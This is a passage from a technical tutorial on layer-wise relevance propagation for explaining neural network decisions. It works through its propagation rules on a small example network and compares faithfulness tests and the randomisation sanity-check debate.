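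In the small network, the gradient alone cannot account for the score. The gradient is (−1, 3) at both (2, 1) and (4, 2), but the score is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second. As Bach and colleagues stress, the gradient also does not always point towards the nearest decision boundary. At (1, 2) the gradient is (1, 1), and lowering both inputs equally leads to the boundary at (−0.5, 0.5), 2.12 away. The nearest boundary point is (1.5, 0.5), 1.58 away.

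### The forward and backward pass

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, during which the program stores the activation of every neuron. The backward pass starts at the output for one class and sets its relevance equal to its score before softmax. It then divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer below, and repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. The user can start from any class, including one that the network did not predict.

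In a linear model, the score is a sum of terms w·x, one for each input, so each input's share of the score is its own term. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to recordings of people walking, describes the method as extending this division to nonlinear models.

Write a_i for the activation of neuron i and w_ij for the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the layer above. The contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i·w_ij, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j, including any bias. The *basic rule*, which many papers call LRP-0 or LRP-z, is

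R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

Each neuron j distributes its relevance among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions to it, and each neuron i in that layer adds up the relevance it receives. The activation function needs no separate rule because relevance passes through it unchanged.

At (2, 1) the hidden neurons output 3 and 1, and the score is 3 − 2 = 1. The output therefore has a relevance of 1 and passes it down as follows:

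- h1 contributed 3 and receives (3/1)·1 = 3.
- h2 contributed −2 and receives (−2/1)·1 = −2.

The contributions to h1 were 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. The contributions to h2 were 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, which add up to 1. Its relevance of −2 therefore splits into (2/1)·(−2) = −4 for x1 and (−1/1)·(−2) = 2 for x2. In total, x1 receives 2 − 4 = −2 and x2 receives 1 + 2 = 3.

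The negative value means x1 counts against class A at this point, which fits the position of the boundary at (3, 1). The input x2 gains relevance through h2 because it reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers A's score. Testers can also use the relevances of the hidden neurons, here 3 and −2, to judge how thorough a test set is.

The relevances add up to 1 in both the hidden layer (3 − 2) and the input layer (−2 + 3). This property is called *conservation*, and Bach and colleagues define LRP by it rather than by a particular rule. They also show that conservation alone permits misleading answers. For example, a rule that split the output's relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions would give h1 0.6 and h2 0.4. These values add up to 1, but h2 would appear to support A even though it lowers A's score.

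### The basic rule and the gradient

For a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient times the input. To see why, let g_j be the rate at which the score changes with the activation of neuron j, and suppose that R_j = a_j·g_j for every neuron in some layer. This is true at the output, where the activation is f and the rate is 1. An active ReLU neuron has a_j = z_j, so the layer below receives

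R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · z_j·g_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·g_j = a_i·g_i,

where the sums run over the active neurons and the last step is the chain rule. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero and carries no relevance. The relation therefore holds in every layer down to the inputs. At (2, 1), multiplying the gradient (−1, 3) by the input gives (−2, 3), as before.

This weakens the contrast with sensitivity analysis, because on such networks the basic rule uses only the gradient and the input values. Its relevances can also jump where the gradient jumps. Near (1, 1), the score is about 2. If x1 is slightly smaller than x2, h2 is inactive and the relevances are about (1, 1). If x1 is slightly larger, they are about (−1, 3). Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured the effect on the image classifier VGG-16. Noise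 with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the basic rule's maps by a median of 1.5% over 40 photographs, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for three other rules.

Multiplying by the input also means that an input of zero always receives zero relevance, so the map depends on which value the data use for empty space. Part of the evidence that a handwritten digit is a 1, for example, is the blank space where a 7 would have its top bar. In one of their MNIST experiments, Bach and colleagues shifted the pixel values to average zero, which gave the blank background a nonzero value that could carry relevance.

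### Rules for small sums and opposing contributions

The basic rule divides by z_j, which can be close to zero when contributions cancel. A neuron with contributions of 1.01 and −1 would split a relevance of 1 into 101 and −100. The *epsilon rule* adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j.

This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget of an attack. With ε = 0.1, the same neuron would pass on relevance of about 9.2 and −9.1. ε also reduces the influence of weak and contradictory contributions, but it absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

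The *gamma rule*, which Grégoire Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. It replaces each weight w_ij in the basic rule with w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺, where w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

R_i = Σ_j a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) · R_j.

With γ = 0, this is the basic rule. For the input (2, 1) to the small network, the input relevances change from (−2, 3) at γ = 0 to (0, 1) at γ = 0.5 and (0.33, 0.67) at γ = 1. As γ grows further, they approach (0.67, 0.33).

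The *alpha-beta rule* of Bach and colleagues handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i = Σ_j ( α·z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β·z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻ ) · R_j, with α + β = 1.

Here z_j⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j and z_j⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. Positive and negative contributions have separate denominators, so they cannot cancel there. The factors α and β control how much weight the map gives to evidence for and against. A common setting is α = 2 and β = −1. Other papers put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2 and β = 1. Anyone copying parameters from one paper into another's formula has to check which convention applies.

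With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The output passes its whole relevance of 1 to h1 and nothing to h2, and h1 then passes 0.67 to x1 and 0.33 to x2. This rule, also called LRP-z+, reverses the ranking of the inputs and leaves out all the evidence against class A. A user who saw only this map would conclude that x1 is the main reason for the answer A, although raising x1 changes the answer to B.

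The setting α = 2, β = −1 keeps the negative evidence, but the β term becomes zero divided by zero when a neuron has no negative contributions, as with h1 at (2, 1). Programs usually drop the term, as Gibaru and Nyiri point out, and h1 then passes on α times its relevance, 4 instead of 2. As a result, the input relevances add up to 3 although the score is 1. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by dividing such a neuron's relevance among its positive contributions alone.

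| Rule at (2, 1) | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Sum of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), usual code | 2 | −1 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), repaired | 2 | −1 | −0.67 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Positive-only (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

All six rows explain the same score of the same network, but x1 counts as evidence for A in some rows and against it in others. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind is meaningful only relative to its mathematical assumptions. Anyone who publishes an LRP relevance map should therefore state the rule and its parameters.

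*Relative LRP* avoids both the small denominators and the parameters. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), Nyiri and Gibaru divide by M_j, the number of neurons that feed neuron j, instead of by z_j. For fully connected layers the rule is R_i = Σ_j z_ij·R_j / M_j. They report better pixel contributions than with other LRP rules on several image classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet50. However, the rule conserves relevance only up to a factor of z_j / M_j, which differs from neuron to neuron. At (2, 1) the hidden relevances are 1.5 and −1, but h1 passes on 2.25 and h2 only −0.5. The inputs receive 0.5 and 1.25, so x1 again appears to support A.

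### What happens to the biases

Unlike the small network, almost every practical network has biases. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron and the bias adds 1, the sum is 4, and the inputs together receive three quarters of the neuron's relevance under the basic rule. In general, the inputs receive the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j, where b_j is the bias and z_j is the sum including the bias.

Bach and colleagues mention that the remaining relevance can be spread over the inputs. The input relevances then add up to the score again, but the inputs get credit for something that would have been there without them. The alternative is to treat each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1 and let it keep its share. Gibaru and Nyiri did this on VGG-16 and found that relevance was conserved except for rounding errors. Under the basic rule, however, the biases kept 92% of the score on average.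 The pixels' positive and negative relevances nearly cancelled, adding up to only the other 8%. A program can therefore pass a conservation check even when the relevance map leaves out most of the score. Under the positive-only rule, the biases kept 16%.

### The justification from Taylor expansion

Proportional division is plausible, but Bach and colleagues also looked for a mathematical reason to prefer one division over another. A *Taylor expansion* approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. If the score is zero at that point x0, which makes it a *root point*, the expansion is

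f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)(x0) · (x_i − x0_i).

Each term belongs to one input and can serve as that input's relevance. These relevances explain the score relative to a state in which the network's output is neutral.

The weakness of this method is that the result depends on the choice of root point. The nearest root to (2, 1) by straight-line distance is (2.1, 0.7), which gives (−1)·(−0.1) = 0.1 for x1 and 3·0.3 = 0.9 for x2. These terms are the changes from the smallest L2 attack in the previous section, reversed and weighted by their effect on the score. The root (3, 1) gives (1, 0). The origin, where the score is also zero, gives (−2, 3) if one uses the gradient from the region around (2, 1). All three pairs add up to exactly 1 because the score is linear in that region, so one cannot choose between them by accuracy.

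*Deep Taylor decomposition* (Montavon et al., 2017) applies the expansion to one neuron at a time instead of the whole network. A single neuron is simple enough for its root points to have a formula. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) gives a short version of the argument for the epsilon rule. The argument assumes that a neuron's relevance is proportional to its output, takes zero activations as the root point, and distributes the relevance in proportion to the Taylor terms. Those terms are the contributions a_i·w_ij, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. But if the bias is nonzero, zero activations are not necessarily a root, because the bias still contributes.

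*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) notes that the positive-only rule also follows from deep Taylor decomposition. Depending on the root points, the same theory therefore supports a rule that gives (−2, 3) or one that gives (0.67, 0.33) for the same decision. The derivation of the positive-only rule also requires positive activations, which the output layer does not guarantee. If the score is negative, all the relevances can have the wrong sign. At (4, 1), where f = 5 − 6 = −1, the rule attributes the decision against A entirely to h1, the only hidden neuron that raised the score. It gives h1 a relevance of −1 and h2 a relevance of 0, and the inputs receive −0.8 and −0.2.

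### Different rules for different layers

Early applications used a single rule throughout the network. According to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, this worked badly for deep image classifiers. With the basic rule, or the epsilon rule with a small constant, the maps are noisy because the gradients of deep networks change erratically from pixel to pixel, an effect called *gradient shattering*. The alpha-beta rule gives smooth maps, but they look much the same whichever class the user asks about. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted the same areas.

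Gibaru and Nyiri measured this second problem on 50 photographs. For each photograph, they ranked the pixels by the size of their relevance, once for VGG-16's highest-scoring class and once for its second-highest. The correlation between the two rankings was 1.00 (to two decimals) with the positive-only rule and 0.76 with the basic rule. Under the positive-only rule, the chosen class influences the division only at the output layer. Below that, relevance follows the strongest positive contributions regardless of the class.

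Practitioners therefore combine rules according to what each layer does:

- Near the output, in the fully connected layers, they use the epsilon rule with a small constant, or the basic rule. Negative contributions matter most here because they separate one class from another.
- In the middle, they use the alpha-beta rule. These are *convolutional* layers, in which each neuron sees only a small patch of the layer below and detects a local pattern. The rule keeps the relevance of such patterns from breaking up into noise.
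- At the pixels, they often use a *flat rule*, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. The map then shows which patches mattered without depending on the brightness of single pixels.

The flat rule is useless in a fully connected layer. In the small network, both hidden neurons receive both inputs, so h1 would pass down 1.5 and 1.5, and h2 would pass down −1 and −1. The result, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't show which input mattered.

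Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared such combinations with single rules on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. The combined rules placed more of the positive relevance inside the boxes and distinguished better between classes. This measure assumes that the networks relied on the objects. To check, the researchers covered either the object or the background, and covering the object lowered the score more. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar combination for images of tissue, with the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

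### Relevance for a single concept

A relevance map shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not what the network recognised there. A highlighted eye, for example, may have mattered for its colour or its shape. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces *concept relevance propagation* (CRP), which separates the contributions of different internal features. CRP runs the usual backward pass, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of all neurons except the selected ones to zero.

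In the small network under the basic rule, keeping only h1 passes down a relevance of 3, which gives (2, 1). Keeping only h2 gives (−4, 2). The two maps add up to the ordinary result, (−2, 3). The relevance of −2 for x1 therefore combines support for A through h1 (2) with stronger opposition through h2 (−4).

In an image classifier, the selected unit is usually a *channel*, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. To identify the pattern, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which the channel had the highest relevance for a class. Earlier methods collected the images with the highest activation, but a channel can be very active without affecting the score. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. CRP traced the decision to channels for a dotted texture on the torso, a red spot and black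 eyes, with the dots contributing most. The researchers named these patterns by interpreting the example images themselves, so the method narrows down the interpretation but does not automate it.

Gibaru and Nyiri examined which channels carry the evidence from a given part of an image, applying the positive-only rule to VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. In the median photograph, the head covered 21% of the picture and received 51% of the pixels' relevance. Half of the head's evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Three of the ten most important channels for the head were also among the ten most important for the body.

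### Attention and normalisation

The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence of *tokens*, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. In its attention layers, every token receives a weighted average of values from other tokens, and the network computes the averaging weights anew for each input. The rules above assume fixed weights, so they do not specify how to divide relevance between the values and the averaging weights.

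Early uses of LRP on transformers covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to identify which attention units matter, and stopped the backward pass at those units instead of continuing to the inputs. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for the whole transformer applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced rules for the remaining parts.

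The simplest case is a product o = a·v in which both factors depend on the input. Gradient times input gives a·v to the factor a and v·a to the factor v, so together they receive twice the available relevance. AttnLRP halves each share. If A holds the averaging weights, V the values and O = A·V the result, the weight A_ji receives

Σ_p A_ji·V_ip · R_jp / (2·O_jp),

and the values receive the other half. In practice a small constant again stabilises the denominator.

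The averaging weights come from a softmax, so raising one lowers the others. AttnLRP gives the softmax input x_i the relevance x_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j), where s_i is the corresponding output and R_i is that output's relevance. For example, inputs of 1 and 0 produce outputs of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the inputs receive about 0.27 and 0. The total relevance falls from 1 to about 0.27, so this step does not conserve relevance by itself.

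Normalisation layers rescale a group of activations by a common measure of their size. Suppose a layer divides each of two activations by the Euclidean length of the pair. For (3, 4) the length is 5, so the first output is 0.6. Doubling both activations would not change this output, so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The total relevance would be lost at this layer. Holding the divisor constant at 5 makes the layer linear, and the first activation receives the full 0.6. Gibaru and Nyiri treat normalisation this way in their experiments.

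*AttnLRP* reports that its explanations are more faithful than those of competing methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. The method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass for the gradient, partly because a program can compute LRP as the input times a gradient with modified local rules. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form to estimate which earlier measurements influence a transformer's forecast.

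### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new type of layer still needs a new rule, and existing software often needs a modified copy of each model. Lee and Millan Arias try to remove both requirements with DynamicLRP, released in December 2025. They define rules for the elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, that programmers combine to build all kinds of layers. Software for training networks already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients.

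That graph does not store everything LRP needs. For c = a + b, the gradient with respect to a and b is always 1, so the software does not need to keep their values. DynamicLRP postpones this step, leaves a marker called a *promise*, and continues along the graph until it reaches operations whose results the software stored. It then recomputes a and b from those results and completes the step.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 kinds of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, without code specific to any model. Lee and Millan Arias tested its relevance maps by blurring the most relevant parts of each image first, then the least relevant first, and measuring the difference in the network's response. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. On a vision transformer, it tied with AttnLRP at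 1.46, which is unsurprising because Lee and Millan Arias had set its rules to imitate AttnLRP. DynamicLRP ran faster than AttnLRP on the transformer but used 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96 GB.

They also tested two language models that answer questions about a text. The token with the highest relevance lay within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. These figures don't show whether the relevance scores also identify the words that led the model to its answer.

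For a sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values. But Bach and colleagues had used this kind of division as their example of a rule that conserves total relevance yet is unrealistic, because it treats evidence against the output as support for it.

### LRP as an optimisation problem

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri offered an alternative to the Taylor argument. They describe relevance as a flow that enters the network at the output and leaves it at the inputs and biases. The flow into each hidden neuron must equal the flow out. Many flows satisfy this condition, so they look for the one closest to a reference division taken from the forward pass. They measure closeness by *relative entropy*, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical. The approach belongs to *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving quantities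 from sources to destinations as efficiently as possible.

At h1, for example, the contributions of 2 and 1 give reference proportions of 2/3 and 1/3. If a flow sends the share p to x1, its relative entropy at this neuron is

p·log(p / (2/3)) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p) / (1/3)),

which is zero only for p = 2/3. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the best flow through the whole network is always unique and always reaches zero. With the positive contributions as the reference, it is the positive-only rule. The signed contributions give the basic rule, and a weighted combination gives the alpha-beta rule.

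The theorem puts the rules in one framework and identifies the neurons where conservation fails, but it does not establish which rule is right. Because the best flow copies the proportions of the reference, choosing a reference amounts to choosing a rule. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their principle neither selects a reference nor guarantees a faithful map.

It did lead them to new rules. One sets α separately for each neuron, equal to its activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so that more active neurons send more relevance to their positive contributions. Another, *Sinkhorn relevance propagation*, compares the amounts on individual connections, rather than the proportions at each neuron, with the reference. Suppose one input reaches the output through two hidden neurons, with equal contributions in the lower layer and contributions of 4 and 1 in the upper one. Ordinary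 LRP uses only the upper layer to divide the score of 5, giving 4 and 1. The Sinkhorn rule uses both layers and gives 3.33 and 1.67. One drawback is that the Sinkhorn relevances, unlike those of the positive-only rule, change if a hidden neuron's activation is multiplied by 9 and its outgoing weight is divided by 9, even though the network still computes the same function.

The following results are for VGG-16. The faithfulness score again compares the effects of blurring the most and least relevant patches, but its scale differs from the one Lee and Millan Arias used. Random maps score about zero.

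| Rule | Score left to biases | Negative share of map | Faithfulness score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| Positive-only | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.16 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), repaired | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.26 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 22 |

The basic rule, which gave the most informative result in the two-input network, performs barely better than chance on this measure. The new rules do not beat the older ones on VGG-16 either, and the Sinkhorn rule takes more than a hundred times as long as the positive-only rule.

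The ranking changed on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden values can be negative. The activity-weighted rule had the highest faithfulness score, 0.249, ahead of 0.216 for a repaired positive-only rule. Without the repair, the positive-only rule lost 45% of the output score in the median image, at neurons that had no positive contributions. The basic rule scored 0.216 and no longer matched gradient times input, which scored 0.063, because the network has normalisation layers and uses a smoother activation function than ReLU.

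## Do relevance maps reflect what the network computes?

At (2, 1), the basic rule treats x1 as evidence against class A, but the positive-only rule treats it as the main evidence for class A. Each map's values add up to the score, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. Researchers instead test a map's *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects what the network's output depends on.

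Faithfulness is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how closely a map matches what a person would have pointed to. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit looks sensible but explains little, because the absence of strokes on the left helps distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The two can also conflict. If a pedestrian detector relies on the picture's average brightness, a faithful map spreads over the whole picture and looks wrong, while a map that outlines the pedestrian is plausible but misleading.

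A clean map does not necessarily reflect what the network computes either. Samek and colleagues compared the file sizes of maps, since noise compresses badly. LRP maps averaged about 154 KB as PNG files and gradient maps about 180 KB. They treat file size as a secondary criterion, and a clean map that highlighted the wrong pixels would compress just as well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking graphic can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They cite two experiments on whether heatmaps help people predict a network's answers. The maps did not help in one and helped only weakly in the other.

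### Removing the most relevant pixels first

*Pixel flipping* tests faithfulness by experiment. The tester destroys the input with the highest relevance, then the next highest, and so on, and records how fast the class score falls. A more faithful ranking should make the score fall faster.

In the small network, we can destroy an input by setting it to 0. At (2, 1), the basic rule ranks x2 first, and destroying x2 lowers the score from 1 to −2. The positive-only rule ranks x1 first, and destroying x1 leaves the score at 1. The test therefore favours the basic rule here, but it checks only the ranking. The score stays at 1 without x1 because h2 switches off, although the basic rule's relevance of −2 for x1 might suggest that the score would rise to 3.

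Bach and colleagues first used the test on black-and-white images, whose pixels one can simply flip. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs by filling squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their summary measure is the *area over the perturbation curve*:

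AOPC = average over all images of Σ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) / (L + 1), for k from 0 to L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals and L is the total number of removals. In the small network, the basic rule's order produces the scores 1, −2 and 0, so the AOPC is (0 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1.33. The positive-only order produces 1, 1 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.33.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. Deconvolution came second. It is an older method that also sends a signal backwards through the network but discards negative evidence. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than removing squares in random order.

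The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule in this experiment. But the basic rule, which is closely related to the epsilon rule, barely beat random maps in Gibaru and Nyiri's test on VGG-16. The network's depth is a likely reason. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also found that the basic rule did worse on VGG-16, which has 21 layers by their count, than on the 13-layer CaffeNet, and they attribute the difference to gradient shattering.

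### The trouble with unnatural inputs

A photograph dotted with squares of random colour resembles nothing in the training data, so its score may fall for that reason rather than because the squares removed evidence. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that this effect alone can make an explanation appear faithful.

The test result also depends on the replacement value. If the tester replaces inputs with 4 instead of 0, removing x2 from (2, 1) raises the score to 6, and removing x1 lowers it to −1, so the positive-only ranking now does better. Random replacement averages over such choices, but the altered pictures are still not natural.

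Hooker and colleagues proposed *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", as a remedy. The tester removes the most relevant pixels from the images, trains a new network on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. The new network was trained on damaged images, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. However, every measurement requires a full training run, and the map explains the original network's decisions, not the new one's. If an image contains two equally good clues and the original network used only one, the new network can learn the other and stay accurate, so a faithful map will look poor.

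Another remedy is to use texts for which the correct answer is known. Bastings and colleagues inserted cue words into texts, checked that the trained network relied on them, and then tested whether each method ranked those words near the top. This tests the methods only on the kind of cue that was inserted.

Testers should use more than one measure of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey report that common measures correlate weakly, and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

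### How much relevance falls on the object

Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared combined rules with single ones by measuring the share of positive relevance that fell inside the boxes around the objects. They also multiplied this share by the ratio of image area to box area, which gives small objects more weight. A uniform map has a weighted value of 1. They used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet and about 10,000 from Pascal VOC, whose pictures often contain several kinds of object.

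| Method | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet (weighted) | ImageNet, VGG-16 (weighted) | ImageNet, VGG-16 (share in box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules, alpha-beta (2, −1) and flat | 2.716 | 1.902 | 71.4% |
| Combined rules, positive-only and flat | 2.598 | 1.704 | 69.0% |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1) throughout | 1.843 | 1.702 | 70.6% |
| Positive-only throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 | 69.9% |
| Basic throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 | 63.2% |
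| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 | 71.0% |
| Uniform map | 1.000 | 1.000 | 54.7% |

The combined rules clearly outperform the single alpha-beta rules on Pascal VOC, where the single rules tend to highlight every object. On ImageNet, the best combination beats the alpha-beta rule by less than one percentage point in the unweighted share. Its advantage there comes from small objects. For boxes covering at most a quarter of the image, its share is 39.7%, compared with 33.2% for the alpha-beta rule.

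A high share of relevance in the box does not prove that a map is faithful to the network. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, puts 71.0% of its relevance there. But its maps hardly change when the weights in the network's top layers are replaced with random numbers.

### Maps that survive random weights

That finding comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues raised the main objection to heatmaps of this kind. Their argument has the following steps:

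1. A network's weights contain what it has learned.
2. A map that explains the network's decisions must therefore depend on the weights.
3. Replacing trained weights with random ones destroys what the network has learned.
4. Some methods produce almost the same map before and after the replacement.
5. Those maps do not explain the network's decisions.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights either all at once, layer by layer from the output downwards, or in only one layer at a time. A companion test compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the measures they used to compare the maps: rank correlation, the correlation of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

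They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't depend on any network, and many looked very similar. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people find edges meaningful, so such maps will look right regardless of what the network does.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) extended the objection to LRP. They found that its common variants also fail the test, and they proved why the positive-only rule fails.

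Under that rule, every neuron divides its relevance into non-negative shares. At (2, 1), h1 gives 67% of its relevance to x1 and 33% to x2, while h2 gives all of its relevance to x1, because only x1 contributes positively to it. The share of x1 in the final map therefore lies between 67% and 100%, whatever the output weights are. If the output weights are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and −2, the score around (2, 1) is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which does not depend on x1. The positive-only rule still gives x1 two thirds of the relevance.

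More layers make this worse. If we add another hidden layer on top, with one neuron that divides its relevance equally between h1 and h2 and another that divides it 80 to 20, the share of x1 must lie between 73% and 83%. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such divisions converges to a *rank-1 matrix*, which turns every set of relevances at the top into a multiple of the same map. The last layer, which determines the class, can then only rescale the map or reverse its sign. Convergence is fast in fully connected layers and slower in convolutional ones.

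Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by inserting random relevances at a chosen layer, passing them down, and checking how similar the resulting maps were. They used 200 images and three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The alpha-beta rule with the setting (2, −1) also converged, although the proof does not cover negative shares. Large enough values of α prevented convergence but produced noisy maps. The basic rule does not converge, because it amounts to gradient times input.

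Sixt and colleagues' comparison with *DeepLIFT*, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input, supports this explanation. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance influence each other, and its maps did not converge. The maps did converge when the researchers removed this interaction.

### The reply to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights but dispute that the randomization test measures this dependence properly. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but their main arguments are easy to check.

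Two kinds of test give conflicting results for guided backpropagation and LRP. Both methods do badly under randomisation, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and *integrated gradients* (which averages gradients along a path from a reference input) when the tester replaces patches of the image with blurred ones.

One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. Part of the index is the factor

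(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A program that ignored the network and drew random pixels each time would pass almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps gradient methods pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights. It also suggests that random weights may make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier.

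Binder and colleagues also reject the third step of the argument, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the small network had a third input that neither hidden neuron used, no new output weights could make that input matter, so a faithful map would show zero for it both before and after randomisation. The researchers demonstrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. LRP marked areas such as a lake surface and grass as irrelevant both before and after the change.

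ResNet-34 has *skip connections*, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in this network, the new class scores still correlated clearly with the old ones, so a faithful relevance map should also have stayed similar.

These arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by their randomisation scores, but they do not address Sixt and colleagues' proof, which involves neither SSIM nor a randomised network. Binder and colleagues show that inputs with no effect on the lower layers must stay irrelevant. In the example with output weights 1 and −1, however, x1 affects the lower layer but not the score, and the positive-only rule still ranks it first.

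A map that ignores the last layers can still do well when testers remove pixels. A likely reason is that most test photographs show one main object, and the tester measures the score of the class the network chose. Hiding whatever activates the network most will usually lower that score. A map can therefore do well by finding what the network responds to, even if it cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

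| Rule | Dependence on the later layers | Removal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, or epsilon with a small constant | Kept | Near chance on VGG-16 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1) | Largely lost in experiments on deep networks | Good |
| Positive-only | Lost as depth increases, by proof | Good |
| Combined rules | Kept near the output, but Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence on ResNet-50 | Better than any single rule, according to Sarpong and Commey |

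The gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows, so a large γ should cause the same loss. Users who want to know why a network preferred one class to another should therefore avoid the positive-only rule in deep networks and compare the maps for both classes whichever rule they choose.

### Which formal properties LRP has

Experimental results depend on the network and images tested, whereas a formal property holds for every network. Sarpong and Commey compared attribution methods by such properties and reached the following conclusions about LRP.

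| Property | Requirement | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The relevances add up to the score | Yes |
| Linearity | The map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their maps | Yes |
| Continuity | The map does not jump when the input changes slightly | Yes |
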